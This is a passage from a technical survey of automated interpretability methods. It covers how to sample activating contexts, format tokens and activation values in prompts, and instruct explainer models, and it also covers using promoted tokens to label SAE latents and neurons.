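A test of what a latent's firing probably means should reflect how often the latent fires at each strength, as decile sampling does. Strong activations should get more weight if the test is meant to show what the latent contributes to the model's computation, because the SAE adds the latent's direction in proportion to its activation. In the worked example, taking the midpoint of each range, the 500 weakest contexts supply about 16% of the total activation and the 40 strongest about 18%. If contexts were selected with probability proportional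 to activation, a sample of 40 would include about seven from each group.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use a related idea to choose which images to show people who rate explanations of vision neurons. In one version, an image's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the square of the neuron's activation on it. This gave much more accurate estimates than uniform sampling for the same number of ratings. They correct the final score for the unequal chances of selection. An explainer reading a list of examples makes no such correction, so a weighted sample will shift the label towards strong activations, which may be what the researcher wants.

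The argument for ignoring weak activations altogether is that they are mostly noise. EleutherAI says they tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller dictionaries. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) likewise found that latents become less specific as their activations weaken, and offers two possible reasons: the model may use activation strength to represent confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may fire most strongly on central examples of the concept. In either case, the weak activations would not be noise, and a good label would have to account for them.

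*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a name taken from a latent's strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Its example is the best-known latent in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which is named after the Golden Gate Bridge but usually fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If the weaker activations have no describable pattern, broad sampling won't produce a better name, and may produce something like the label about prepositions. In that case, it would be sensible to keep the name and state the activation level above which it applies.

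Choi and colleagues give a simpler reason for using top examples: earlier work had often found them useful. They concede that their labels do not represent a neuron's behaviour at every activation strength. Their scoring set contains the 20 texts from the validation set with the strongest activations and 5 random ones, so their scores could not measure what they lost by ignoring weaker activations.

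There is also good reason to treat neurons differently from latents, because a neuron has a non-zero value on nearly every token. A uniform draw from its "activating" contexts would consist largely of text on which it is barely above zero. The comparison by Paulo et al. covers only SAE latents, and broad sampling may well do worse on neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) instead suggests that highly activating inputs alone may describe SAE latents better than they describe neurons, because latents are closer to having a single meaning. The food latent fits this suggestion, but the buffer latent doesn't.

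Many neurons have several unrelated uses, and no sampling method will help much if the explainer has to fit them all into one phrase. One solution is to sort the contexts first and explain each group separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron's activating text segments as a mixture of groups $D_1, \ldots, D_K$, each associated with a different concept. For each group it looks for the explanation

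$$E_k^* = \arg\max_{E}\ \text{Score}(E, D_k),$$

where the score measures how well explanation $E$ predicts the neuron's activation on text set aside for testing. An older method for vision models, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe, divides a neuron's activation range into five buckets and explains each one. The two methods suit different neurons. A neuron that fires equally strongly on court rulings and on cake recipes needs grouping by subject, and activation buckets would leave the two mixed together.

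### How many contexts

Secondary accounts disagree about how many excerpts Bills et al. gave GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht say the top 20 out of 50,000 inputs. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* says five, each 64 tokens long, and reports that using more did not significantly raise the scores. Five is almost certainly right, because that account also gives the comparison behind the number. *Circuit Insights* broadly agrees, citing earlier work as showing little improvement beyond 5 to 10 top examples. The figure of 20 may come from another step in the pipeline, such as scoring. Choi and colleagues say they follow Bills et al. in putting the top 20 texts into the scoring set.

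Paulo and colleagues found that somewhat larger numbers helped:

| Contexts shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

These results don't really conflict with the 2023 finding. The strongest contexts tend to resemble one another, so the sixth adds little to the first five. A broad sample has more variety to cover. If one use of a latent accounts for a fraction $f$ of its activating contexts, a random sample of $n$ contexts misses that use with probability about $(1-f)^n$. For a use that makes up 5% of the contexts, this probability is about 60% with 10 contexts, 36% with 20, 13% with 40 and 5% with 60.

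Scores fell slightly from 40 contexts to 60, although by this reasoning they should have risen. The drop is within the noise, and any gain would have been small, because a label that omits 5% of a latent's contexts loses very little accuracy. Paulo and colleagues note that the scores level off "at least with the explainer model we used", a version of Llama 70B compressed to 4 bits per weight. A stronger model might make better use of a longer list.

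Choi and colleagues vary the number of contexts the explainer sees between 10 and 20 from one prompt to the next to obtain different candidate labels.

### Near-duplicates

A longer list of contexts adds nothing if they are copies of one another. Licence notices, cookie warnings and syndicated articles recur often in web text. The subject model computes the same activations for the same tokens, so if the text that most activates a unit occurs 50 times in the corpus, identical copies can fill a top-40 list. Duplicates affect a uniform draw less. In a set of 1,000 contexts, those 50 copies make up only 5%, so a draw of 40 would include about two.

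Allowing only one context per document helps, as does dropping any context whose tokens around the peak activation match those of one already on the list. Drawing from the top 200 or 1,000 contexts instead of taking the top 40 also helps, unless copies fill the longer list too. The program should remove duplicates before it splits the contexts into one set for explanation and another for scoring. Otherwise, a label that merely describes the repeated text will score well on other copies of it.

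Contexts can also be too similar without being copies. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which found neurons with a different theme in each corpus, included a control usable with any explainer. Its annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, the top ten for 33 random directions, and 29 sets of ten random sentences. An explainer that writes confident labels for the random sets will do the same for a unit with no pattern. The random directions test whether an apparent theme is specific to neurons.

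### How long each context should be

Paulo et al. used 32-token contexts and found that slightly changing the length made no significant difference to the scores. Many latents need fewer than 32 tokens. EleutherAI looked for GPT-2 latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. It selected latents with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A substantial share of the latents in early layers still fired, which showed that they didn't need the original context.

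Other latents depend on text from much further back. A latent might fire on a character's name only if the character died three paragraphs earlier, and a 32-token context would then include the name but not the death. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such latents badly. They let low scores filter out the resulting labels and left long-range latents for later work, because longer contexts would give the explainer much more text to process. Forty contexts of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens, while 40 contexts of 256 tokens come to 10,240. Only five of the longer contexts would fit in the original 1,280 tokens.

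It would make more sense to use long contexts only for latents that need them. One way to find these latents is to run the 32-token excerpts through the subject model on their own. If a latent fires in the full sequence but not in the excerpt, it depends on something outside the excerpt. The researcher can then lengthen the excerpt until the latent fires again.

The position of the active token also matters. In Paulo et al.'s contexts it can be anywhere, but the activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If every position is equally likely, a quarter of the contexts show at most seven tokens before the active one, and most of the text in those contexts could not have influenced the activation. Placing the active token nearer the end would fix this, but a few tokens after it are still worth keeping because some latents are easier to recognise from what comes next. Paulo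 et al. describe one, also at layer 32, that fires where the next words are likely to concern reputation and has no simple description in terms of the preceding text.

### Adding contexts where the unit is silent

All the procedures so far show the explainer only contexts in which the unit fires. Such contexts can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. For the earlier latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a prompt of 40 activating contexts would not rule out the label "the word *stop*".

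Showing the explainer random non-activating contexts helps as little as using them in a test, because almost none of them contain the word "stop". They would show that the latent doesn't fire on weather reports or shoe advertisements, but the activating examples gave no reason to think it did.

Contexts that resemble the activating ones are much more informative. The easiest way to find them is to search the recorded text for the same tokens where the latent stayed at zero. For the "stop" latent, this search would find "the next bus stop" and "stop at the border", and an explainer that saw them would have to consider the preceding word.

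The SAE itself can also be used to find harder contexts. Paulo and colleagues, who like EleutherAI wanted such contexts for testing labels, suggest looking for other latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to the target's. The contexts that activate these neighbours may be near misses for the target, but neighbours can fire together, so the program has to check that the target was inactive there. EleutherAI says its own attempt did not thoroughly account for co-firing.

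The neighbours' usefulness will vary from latent to latent. In a sample of closely aligned pairs, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired in largely separate places, and that in another 15.3% one latent's firings fell mostly within the other's. In one pair of the first kind, from the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. A few contexts from the second latent would stop an explainer from labelling the first as "determiners". When a latent's firings lie mostly within its neighbour's, the neighbour's remaining contexts are even more useful, because they show the exact limits of what the narrower latent fires on.

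The explainer in Paulo et al. saw only activating contexts, so their scores don't measure how much it would help to add non-activating ones. But explanations clearly need to be more precise. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten new examples for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the model wrote texts that did not activate the latent. Using their own explanations, Choi and colleagues found that steering a model works better with explanations that also predict the related contexts in which a neuron doesn't fire.

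Showing the explainer non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones is likely to raise measured scores only if the test also includes such contexts, since broad labels already do well when the non-activating contexts are random. The test contexts should be different from those in the prompt, because an explainer can easily write a label that excludes the particular contexts it was shown.

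## Showing tokens and activation values in the prompt

An explainer model reads text, so the program has to write out each selected excerpt and mark where the unit fired and perhaps how strongly. The most detailed format uses about four times as many tokens as the plain excerpt, and with the explainers of 2023 it often produced worse labels.

### One excerpt in four formats

Paulo and colleagues' prompt contains the sample excerpt "and he was over the moon to find". It illustrates a latent for common idioms, with activations of 5 on "over", 6 on "the" and 9 on "moon".

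Bills and colleagues put one token on each line, followed by a tab and the activation:

```
and      0
 he      0
 was     0
 over    5
 the     6
 moon    9
 to      0
 find    0
```

This format omits nothing, but the explainer has to piece the sentence together from a column of tokens. It is also long, because each token in the excerpt adds a tab, a number and a line break.

A shorter format keeps the excerpt as ordinary text and lists the strong tokens underneath:

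```
and he was over the moon to find
Strong tokens: over, the, moon
```

A list doesn't show *which* occurrence of a word was active. Take the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Below the excerpt "don't stop at the next bus stop", the list would just contain "stop", and the explainer could not tell that the latent ignored the bus stop. Marking the tokens in place avoids this:

```
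and he was <<over the moon>> to find
```

EleutherAI uses these double angle brackets, while Lee and colleagues use square brackets and Choi and colleagues use double curly ones. Paulo and colleagues keep the marked text and put the values on a second line below it:

```
Activations: ("over", 5), (" the", 6), (" moon", 9)
```

Forty contexts of 32 tokens take up 1,280 tokens as plain text and about 5,100 in the column format. Marking one stretch per context takes about 1,400, and also listing three values for each context brings the total to roughly 2,100. The lists get longer the more often the unit fires. Each listed value takes about six tokens, so marking with listed values becomes longer than the column format once half the tokens in an excerpt are active.

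Neuronpedia still offers the column format, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares it with other methods. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also gives GPT-4o the activation values for eight top contexts. A newer, much sparser format on Neuronpedia shows 24 tokens around the strongest activation and identifies the token at the peak.

### Scaling the activations

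Raw activations are hard to interpret on their own, because 15 may be the strongest value one latent ever reaches and a weak one for another. Programs therefore usually convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $a_{\max}$ is the unit's highest activation, one version of the conversion is

$$v_t = \left\lfloor 10 \cdot \frac{\max(a_t, 0)}{a_{\max}} \right\rfloor,$$

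where the half-brackets mean rounding down. To see how it works, suppose that the idiom latent's maximum is 24 and that its raw activations in the excerpt are 0.4 on "was", 12.1 on "over", 14.9 on "the", 22.3 on "moon" and 1.0 on "to". For "moon" the formula gives $10 \times 22.3 / 24 = 9.3$, which becomes 9. The values for "over" and "the" become 5 and 6, and the two weak activations become 0.

That loss is harmless here, but it can matter when the sample includes weak contexts. In the earlier sampling example, the strongest activation was about 10, and half of the 1,000 contexts never reached 1. Rounding down turns every activation in those 500 contexts into 0. A uniform draw of 40 would then include about 20 excerpts in which the unit seems inactive, although the program chose them because the unit fired.

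Giving every non-zero activation a value of at least 1 would solve this. Dividing by each excerpt's own maximum would also solve it, but every excerpt would then peak at 10, and the prompt would no longer show which excerpts had strong activations and which had weak ones.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating labels, uses a compromise between marks and numbers. It puts single curly brackets around tokens with a scaled activation below 4 and double curly brackets around tokens with a higher one.

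### Choosing which tokens to mark

A format with marks needs a rule for how strong an activation must be to earn one. For the raw values above, common rules give quite different results:

| Rule | Cut-off | Marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 0 | was over the moon to |
| 30% of the excerpt's maximum | 6.7 | over the moon |
| 70% of the excerpt's maximum | 15.6 | moon |
| 60% of the latent's maximum | 14.4 | the moon |
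| Top tenth of the excerpt's tokens | – | moon |
| At least three tokens | – | over the moon |

An explainer that saw only "moon" marked here, "home" in "till the cows come home" and "eye" in "more than meets the eye" might still work out that the latent responds to idioms. Marking the whole phrases would make this easier.

Lee and colleagues mark tokens at or above the 90% quantile. If the program computes that quantile within a 64-token excerpt, it marks about six tokens whether the unit fired on one token or thirty. Choi and colleagues also use a quantile, but adjust it so that the explainer always sees at least three marked tokens. A minimum like this ensures that every prompt contains marks, but if it were applied to every excerpt, it would add misleading marks for any unit that fires on a single token at a time.

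*Semantic Regexes* marks tokens whose activation reaches a set share of the unit's overall maximum, 60% for one method and 30% for another, and merges neighbouring marked tokens into one stretch. This works for a prompt made up of the 10 or 20 strongest contexts but would fail with a broad sample. In the worked distribution, 870 of the 1,000 contexts stay below 30% of the maximum, so about 35 of 40 randomly drawn excerpts would have no marks.

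A threshold set as a share of the excerpt's maximum activation always marks at least the peak token, so it is safer for broad samples. EleutherAI offers this option for latents that fire on many tokens. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses Delphi's format with Claude Sonnet 5 as the explainer, but replaces Delphi's cut-off of 0.3 times the excerpt's maximum with a fixed threshold. Most of these numbers seem to be conventions rather than the results of tests.

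### The 2023 comparison

Lee and colleagues compared the column format with four alternatives on neurons from GPT-2 XL. They kept the rest of the procedure the same and used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. Their tests included three measures:

- **Simulation scores**, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer. The table gives the averages for randomly chosen neurons.
- **Neuron puzzles**, 19 artificial activation patterns that Bills and colleagues had built to have a known correct explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated and correct explanations.
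- **Ratings** from 1 to 5 by five of the authors, who did not know which format had produced which explanation. Each rated one neuron per layer, for 240 evaluations per explainer.

| Format | Prompt tokens | Simulation, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Puzzles, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column of tokens and values | 2,338 | 0.096 / 0.121 | 0.842 / 0.856 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
| Text, then list | 959 | 0.125 / 0.124 | 0.850 / 0.866 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
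| Bracketed text | 886 | 0.113 / 0.124 | 0.841 / 0.860 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
| Bracketed text, then list | 1,032 | 0.124 / 0.119 | 0.851 / 0.864 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
| Bracketed text, then list with values | 1,360 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 0.849 / 0.864 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

The prompt lengths include instructions and sample explanations, so prompts in the column format are 2.6 times as long as those with bracketed text, rather than four times. The column format's length was a practical problem in 2023, when most of the models in the study had context windows of only about 4,096 tokens.

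With GPT-3.5, every alternative beat the column on simulation scores and ratings. The simple list did best, and the authors chose its explanation as the best of the five 32.5% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the column. The gain of 0.029 in simulation score is several times the standard error, which was at most 0.004. Most formats also beat the column on the puzzles, but with only 19 puzzles, these results are on the edge of statistical significance.

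The advantage almost disappeared with GPT-4. Average simulation scores for random neurons ranged from 0.119 to 0.124 across formats, with standard errors of about 0.005. The authors chose each format's explanation as the best 18% to 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected if all five formats were equally good.

The formats differ in whether they keep the text in one piece and whether they include activation values, and both differences seem to have affected GPT-3.5's explanations. Bracketed text with a list of values was rated 0.35 points higher than the column, though the two contain nearly the same information. Removing the values raised the rating by another 0.35 points. Lee and colleagues concluded that explainers struggle with too much complexity, but their GPT-4 results hardly support this.

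They also compared GPT-3.5's explanations for 3,880 neurons with OpenAI's published explanations. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 for the column format and between 0.87 and 0.88 for the alternatives. OpenAI had used the column format, so the alternatives had no built-in advantage.

On neurons that OpenAI had found relatively easy to explain, GPT-3.5 averaged a simulation score of 0.293 with the simple list and GPT-4 only 0.225. The two samples contained different neurons, but the gap is about ten standard errors, and the authors rated GPT-4's explanations slightly higher. Whatever caused the gap, these scores are a poor guide to which *explainer* is better. Comparing formats with a single explainer avoids this problem.

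### Marks and values in later tests

Choi and colleagues repeated the main comparison in 2024 with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer and neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 2,000 neurons, explanations written from marked text scored higher than those written from the column of tokens and values. Their scorer had been fine-tuned on explanations written from marked text, which could have favoured that format. They therefore repeated the test on 100 neurons with an ordinary Llama 70B scorer, and marked text scored higher again.

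*FADE* seems to contradict this. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found that numbers did slightly better than marks. They used three measures of how well a label matches a unit's activations. Clarity is high if texts written to fit the label activate the unit more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the label activate the unit more strongly than texts that don't, and purity is high if few texts that don't fit the label activate it strongly.

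| Units | Format | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Marks | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Neurons | Numbers | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| SAE latents | Marks | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE latents | Numbers | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Puri and colleagues tested a different format from Choi and colleagues, although they describe the two results as contradictory. The numeric format in *FADE* leaves each sentence whole and puts the strongest tokens and their values after it, for example "harmonies": 9 and "resounded": 8 for a sentence about a choir. This is much closer to the simple list that did so well with GPT-3.5 than to a column. Both results fit the view that breaking up the text makes explanations worse and that putting numbers after it does not.

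The test by Paulo and colleagues is cleaner, because it changes only whether the values appear after the marked text. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with values and 0.75 without, the median detection score was 0.74 with values and 0.73 without, and the embedding score was 0.68 either way. The differences are about as large as the uncertainty in a median over some 500 latents, so the values may not have helped. EleutherAI had also found that giving the explainer extra information, such as activation values, did not significantly improve the scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B latents.

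These experiments used explainers no newer than GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Work with later models tends to adopt a prompt format without testing it, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues do with Claude Sonnet 5. Some recent papers still use an older explainer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies relatives of SAEs that read several layers or models at once, gives GPT-4o marked tokens with five tokens of context on either side.

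Current models are unlikely to have trouble reading a column of tokens, since GPT-4 could already do it. The format probably still matters because it can leave out information. If a text contains "stop" several times but the list shows it only once, no explainer can tell from the list which one was active. Shorter prompts also still cost less.

### When tokens are not words

Most language models divide text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so common words become one token and rare ones stay in pieces. In the examples on Neuronpedia, "tycoon" appears as "ty" and "coon", and the name Ocasio-Cortez is split into seven tokens: "O", "c", "asio", "-", "C", "ort" and "ez". For the latent shown with that name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label about words that begin with "Oc", or with "O" and another consonant.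 The label may be right, but the latent could also respond to the politician's name and just happen to fire on the "c" token.

When a word is split into several tokens, Puri and colleagues average the tokens' activations before scaling them. This keeps words readable but weakens activations that fall on a single token. If the scaled activations on "O", "c" and "asio" were 0, 9 and 0, the word would get a 3 and lose its double brackets.

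Averaging can also hide the correct explanation. One neuron described by Choi and colleagues has top contexts that include "OBTAIN", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов". The words have little meaning in common, but nearly all contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent. An explanation that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" had a simulation score of 0.86. An explanation about stability and reliability, which makes sense only if one reads whole words, scored 0.08. Putting brackets around the exact token within the whole word would show the explainer both.

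Some tokens contain only part of a character. A letter outside the basic Latin alphabet takes up two or more bytes, and byte-pair encoding can split them between tokens. Decoding one of these tokens by itself produces a placeholder symbol or nonsense. Many tools instead print a stand-in for every byte, so a list of tokens on Neuronpedia includes "Ŀ", "ŀ" and "ÈĻ", the last of which is the Romanian letter "ș". Choi and colleagues list split characters as a limitation of their token-by-token marking. One remedy is to extend each mark to the nearest character boundary and decode the marked text as a whole.

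Damaged text in the corpus can cause similar confusion. GPT-5 gave one Gemma latent the label "0", and the text shown beside it contains "xe2x80x9cmandatoryxe". The characters before "mandatory" are the byte codes for an opening quotation mark, with the backslashes missing. If the latent fires on the 0 in "x80", the label is correct about the token, but "garbled quotation marks" might be a better description because it explains where the 0 comes from.

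### Special tokens and stray delimiters

If an excerpt contains a chat model's special tokens and the explainer uses the same tokens, the explainer's software may treat them as real instructions. The prompt would then appear to end halfway through the excerpt. Deleting the special tokens avoids this, but it also removes the tokens that should be marked for units that fire on them.

Choi and colleagues adapted their scorer to special tokens by adding four new tokens to its vocabulary, spelled almost like the originals, and substituting them wherever a special token appeared in the input. Similar harmless look-alikes should also work in an explainer's prompt.

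Ordinary text can also contain the symbols used as marks. Square brackets are common in program code and Wikipedia references, double angle brackets are an operator in C++, and double curly brackets often appear in web templates. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* marks active tokens with French quotation marks, so an explainer might mistake quoted phrases in a French excerpt for active tokens. In the column format, a token that is a line break splits its row in two. Neuronpedia displays line breaks as a visible arrow, which would also work in a prompt. A program can also check each excerpt for the chosen marks and switch to another pair if it finds them.

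### Latents that fire nearly everywhere

Marking active tokens is useful only if most tokens are left unmarked. When a latent fires on half the tokens in an excerpt, marking every active token gives the explainer a list of ordinary words and punctuation. A higher activation threshold for marking can help if the strongest activations have something in common that the weak ones lack.

Marking the activating tokens doesn't always reveal the pattern. EleutherAI labelled the latents in a small circuit of the model Pythia, marking only activations above 70% of the maximum. For one latent, the explainer found just "function words and punctuation marks" with no interesting pattern. The clue was in the tokens that this latent makes more likely to come next, which include "her", "she" and "herself". No way of marking the input would have revealed that, because the marked tokens are related by the word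 they lead the model to predict.

### Labels that describe the prompt

An explainer that finds no pattern in the text sometimes describes the formatting instead. For the "ab" neuron, one explanation that Choi and colleagues sampled says that activation occurs on "specific delimited terms". This is true of every excerpt in the prompt, so it doesn't help predict the neuron's activations, and its simulation score was 0.04. Paulo and colleagues and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tell the explainer not to mention the formatting marks.

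Such an instruction doesn't always work. One Gemma label on Neuronpedia contains the explainer's working, which compares candidate phrases such as "identifying things" and refers to parts of the prompt by their headings. A search for those headings, or for words like "delimited" and "highlighted", would find most labels of this kind. The program should set the matches aside for checking instead of deleting them, because some latents do fire on brackets.

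## Instructing the explainer and choosing the model

The explainer receives instructions on what to look for and how to write its answer, followed by the contexts. Published tests suggest that using a very small explainer model lowers scores substantially, while most other choices change them by a few hundredths. The main exception is telling the explainer how a latent affects the subject model's output, which can lead to labels that no selection of contexts would produce.

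### What one prompt asks for

Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it is a "meticulous AI researcher" who studies patterns in language. They ask it to find what some marked words have in common, without mentioning neurons or SAEs. Leaving out these terms presumably discourages labels that begin "this neuron fires on". After explaining the marks and the activation values, they add several instructions, most of which are meant to prevent a familiar fault.

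The prompt includes two requests for a short answer, because explainers tend to hedge by adding clauses. These requests only partly work. The label for the earlier latent that fires on "plus" is 34 words long and covers logical operators, contrast and "supplementary details", but never mentions "plus". The prompt also includes a request for an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns", which encourages longer answers. The usual scores don't penalise length, although Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are generally more useful.

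They also forbid lists of possible interpretations. Otherwise, an explainer unable to choose between contracts and formal language in general could list both, and a scorer would accept any context that fitted either. But some units have several uses. Puri and colleagues allow a unit to encode unrelated topics as long as its label describes all of them, and an explainer told to avoid lists may name only the most common use. It would be safer to forbid "A or possibly B" and explicitly allow "A, and also B".

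The explainer is allowed to leave out uninformative examples. Among 40 contexts drawn from the whole range of activations, a few will probably be noise, and a label written to cover all 40 ends up like the earlier one about prepositions and articles. But a use that makes up 5% of a latent's contexts supplies only about two of the 40, which the explainer can easily mistake for noise.

Another instruction is to summarise the pattern instead of listing important tokens. A label that only listed "return", "retreat" and "circle back" would not cover other synonyms. For the "ab" neuron, though, the list of word fragments was a better label than the summary about stability.

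The explainer must also keep the marks out of its answer and begin the last line with a fixed tag, so that a program can extract the label and discard any working before it. Puri and colleagues found that the smallest explainer they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, often failed to keep to the required structure. Stronger models can make formatting mistakes too. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, which lists labels from one of the site's own prompts, includes this one by OpenAI's o3: "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". Only the last two words are the label. A tag marks where the answer starts, but the explainer may still put its working after it.

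Paulo and colleagues' published comparisons don't vary these instructions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Where prompts disagree

Puri and colleagues tell the explainer to concentrate on the marked tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), which labels neurons, SAE latents and small trained additions to a model's weights, tells GPT-5 mini nearly the opposite, that it may need the surrounding words to understand why a unit fires. The first instruction suits a latent that fires on one word regardless of the topic, but it would work badly for the food latent if the food usually appeared outside the marked tokens.

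Puri and colleagues also tell the explainer that an activation depends only on the words before the marked token, and ask it not to rely on later ones. This prevents the explainer from attributing an activation to a word the subject model had not yet processed, but it also excludes the best evidence for latents like the reputation latent described earlier.

A third difference is whether the explainer may decline to give a label. Paulo and colleagues always require one, while Puri and colleagues have the explainer return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences share no coherent theme. The random sentence sets from the BERT study would be a good test of this option, since the explainer should decline to label nearly all of them. The explainer declines too often if a second attempt finds high-scoring labels for many of the units it left unlabeled.

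### Worked examples

Most prompts include at least one worked example, a set of marked contexts followed by the label that the explainer should have written. The explainer picks up habits as well as format from these examples. In the idiom example from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The three excerpts are weak evidence for "conveying positive sentiment", since they don't show that the latent would fail to activate on a negative idiom. An explainer that imitates this example will add qualifications too readily. One of Puri and colleagues' examples is better. Its sentences have unrelated subjects, and the answer is just "Presence of the word 'all'".

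It is unclear how many examples to include. Choi and colleagues took theirs from the 19 neuron puzzles and tested different numbers on 1,000 Llama neurons, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. One example gave better simulation scores than several. Puri and colleagues got the opposite result on latents from a Gemma SAE:

| Worked examples | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
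| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Most of the gain had come by five examples. Going from none to twenty lengthened the average prompt from 1,423 tokens to 3,393.

The two tests differ in the kind of unit, the measure and the examples, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Choi and colleagues suspected that fewer examples lead to more varied labels, which helps when one generates many labels and keeps the best. They acknowledged that this doesn't fully explain the result, because one example also worked better when they generated a single label. Another possibility is that the artificial puzzles don't look much like real Llama neurons, so each additional puzzle makes the labels less accurate. If so, the quality of the examples matters more than their number, and a few real units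 with carefully checked labels would be the safest choice.

### Asking for reasoning first

Asking a language model to reason step by step before it answers improves its performance on many tasks, so several groups tried this with the explainer. In Paulo and colleagues' version, the explainer first lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them. It then writes down what the excerpts as a whole share, and finally states a hypothesis.

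This made no clear difference. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with or without the steps. Detection was 0.73 with them and 0.74 without, and the embedding score was 0.65 with them and 0.68 without. The paper's main text reports no significant improvement, but its appendix reports a slight increase, which the table beside it does not support. Since the steps also made labelling much slower, Paulo and colleagues left them out of their main experiments.

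The demonstration given to the explainer may not have helped. Its sample reasoning about idioms lists the first and third excerpts as having the highest activations, but the second peaks at 8, the same as the third. The reasoning then includes a check for anything missed, which leads to the doubtful remark about positive sentiment.

EleutherAI had seen the same tendency in its 2024 tests on GPT-2 and Llama latents. Explainers that reasoned first would "overthink", focus on irrelevant details and end with vague labels. EleutherAI suspected that this was partly due to the explainer's size or the compression of its weights. Choi and colleagues found that reasoning steps lowered simulation scores on 2,000 neurons, and again suggested a loss of variety as the cause. Their reasoning prompt contained two worked examples. If the comparison prompt contained only one, as their prompts usually did,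 the extra example may have caused part of the drop.

*Semantic Regexes* asks GPT-4o mini for descriptions in a formal pattern language instead of English, and the model followed the syntax better when it wrote a short explanation first. Writing the explanation first does not necessarily help the model find the pattern, though.

All of these explainers were 2024 models following a fixed script. Later models such as o3 and GPT-5 mini were trained to reason at length before answering, and could in principle check each hypothesis against all 40 contexts. Researchers already use both as explainers, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of explainers with and without such reasoning. A model whose reasoning can be switched off would make this comparison simple. The test should include non-activating contexts that closely resemble the activating ones, because the most likely benefit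 is a more precise label.

### Adding the tokens a latent promotes

Besides the text that makes a latent fire, an explainer can use evidence about the effects a latent has when it fires. The kind of evidence about effects that takes the least compute requires no text.

A language model's last step multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Latent $i$ contributes $z_i d_i$ to the SAE's reconstruction, its activation times its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If that contribution reached the end of the model unchanged, it would alter the logits by roughly

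$$\Delta = z_i\, W_U d_i.$$

The largest entries of $W_U d_i$ belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most. If the entry for "she" is 0.3 and the entry for "the" is 0, an activation of 10 raises the logit of "she" by 3, which multiplies its odds relative to "the" by $e^3$, or about 20.

EleutherAI's example is the Pythia latent described earlier, L4_12420, whose marked tokens showed no pattern. After the explainer received the ten most promoted tokens, all forms of "she" or "her", it revised its explanation to mention pronouns for a female subject. EleutherAI gives the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns", although "promotes female pronouns" would fit the list better. Even a correct label like this is hard to test with a detection score, because the scorer has to work out where Pythia would predict such a pronoun.

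Neuronpedia now combines both kinds of evidence in one prompt by adding the ten most promoted tokens to its 24-token excerpts. The format is an attempt to reproduce the one Anthropic used to label the units in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal units influence one another and its output. The extra tokens can clarify an ambiguous excerpt, as with the o3 label about photo captions. The context displayed with that label, "A man walks out of a branch of", could come from any news story, but the photography terms among the promoted tokens suggest that it is a caption.

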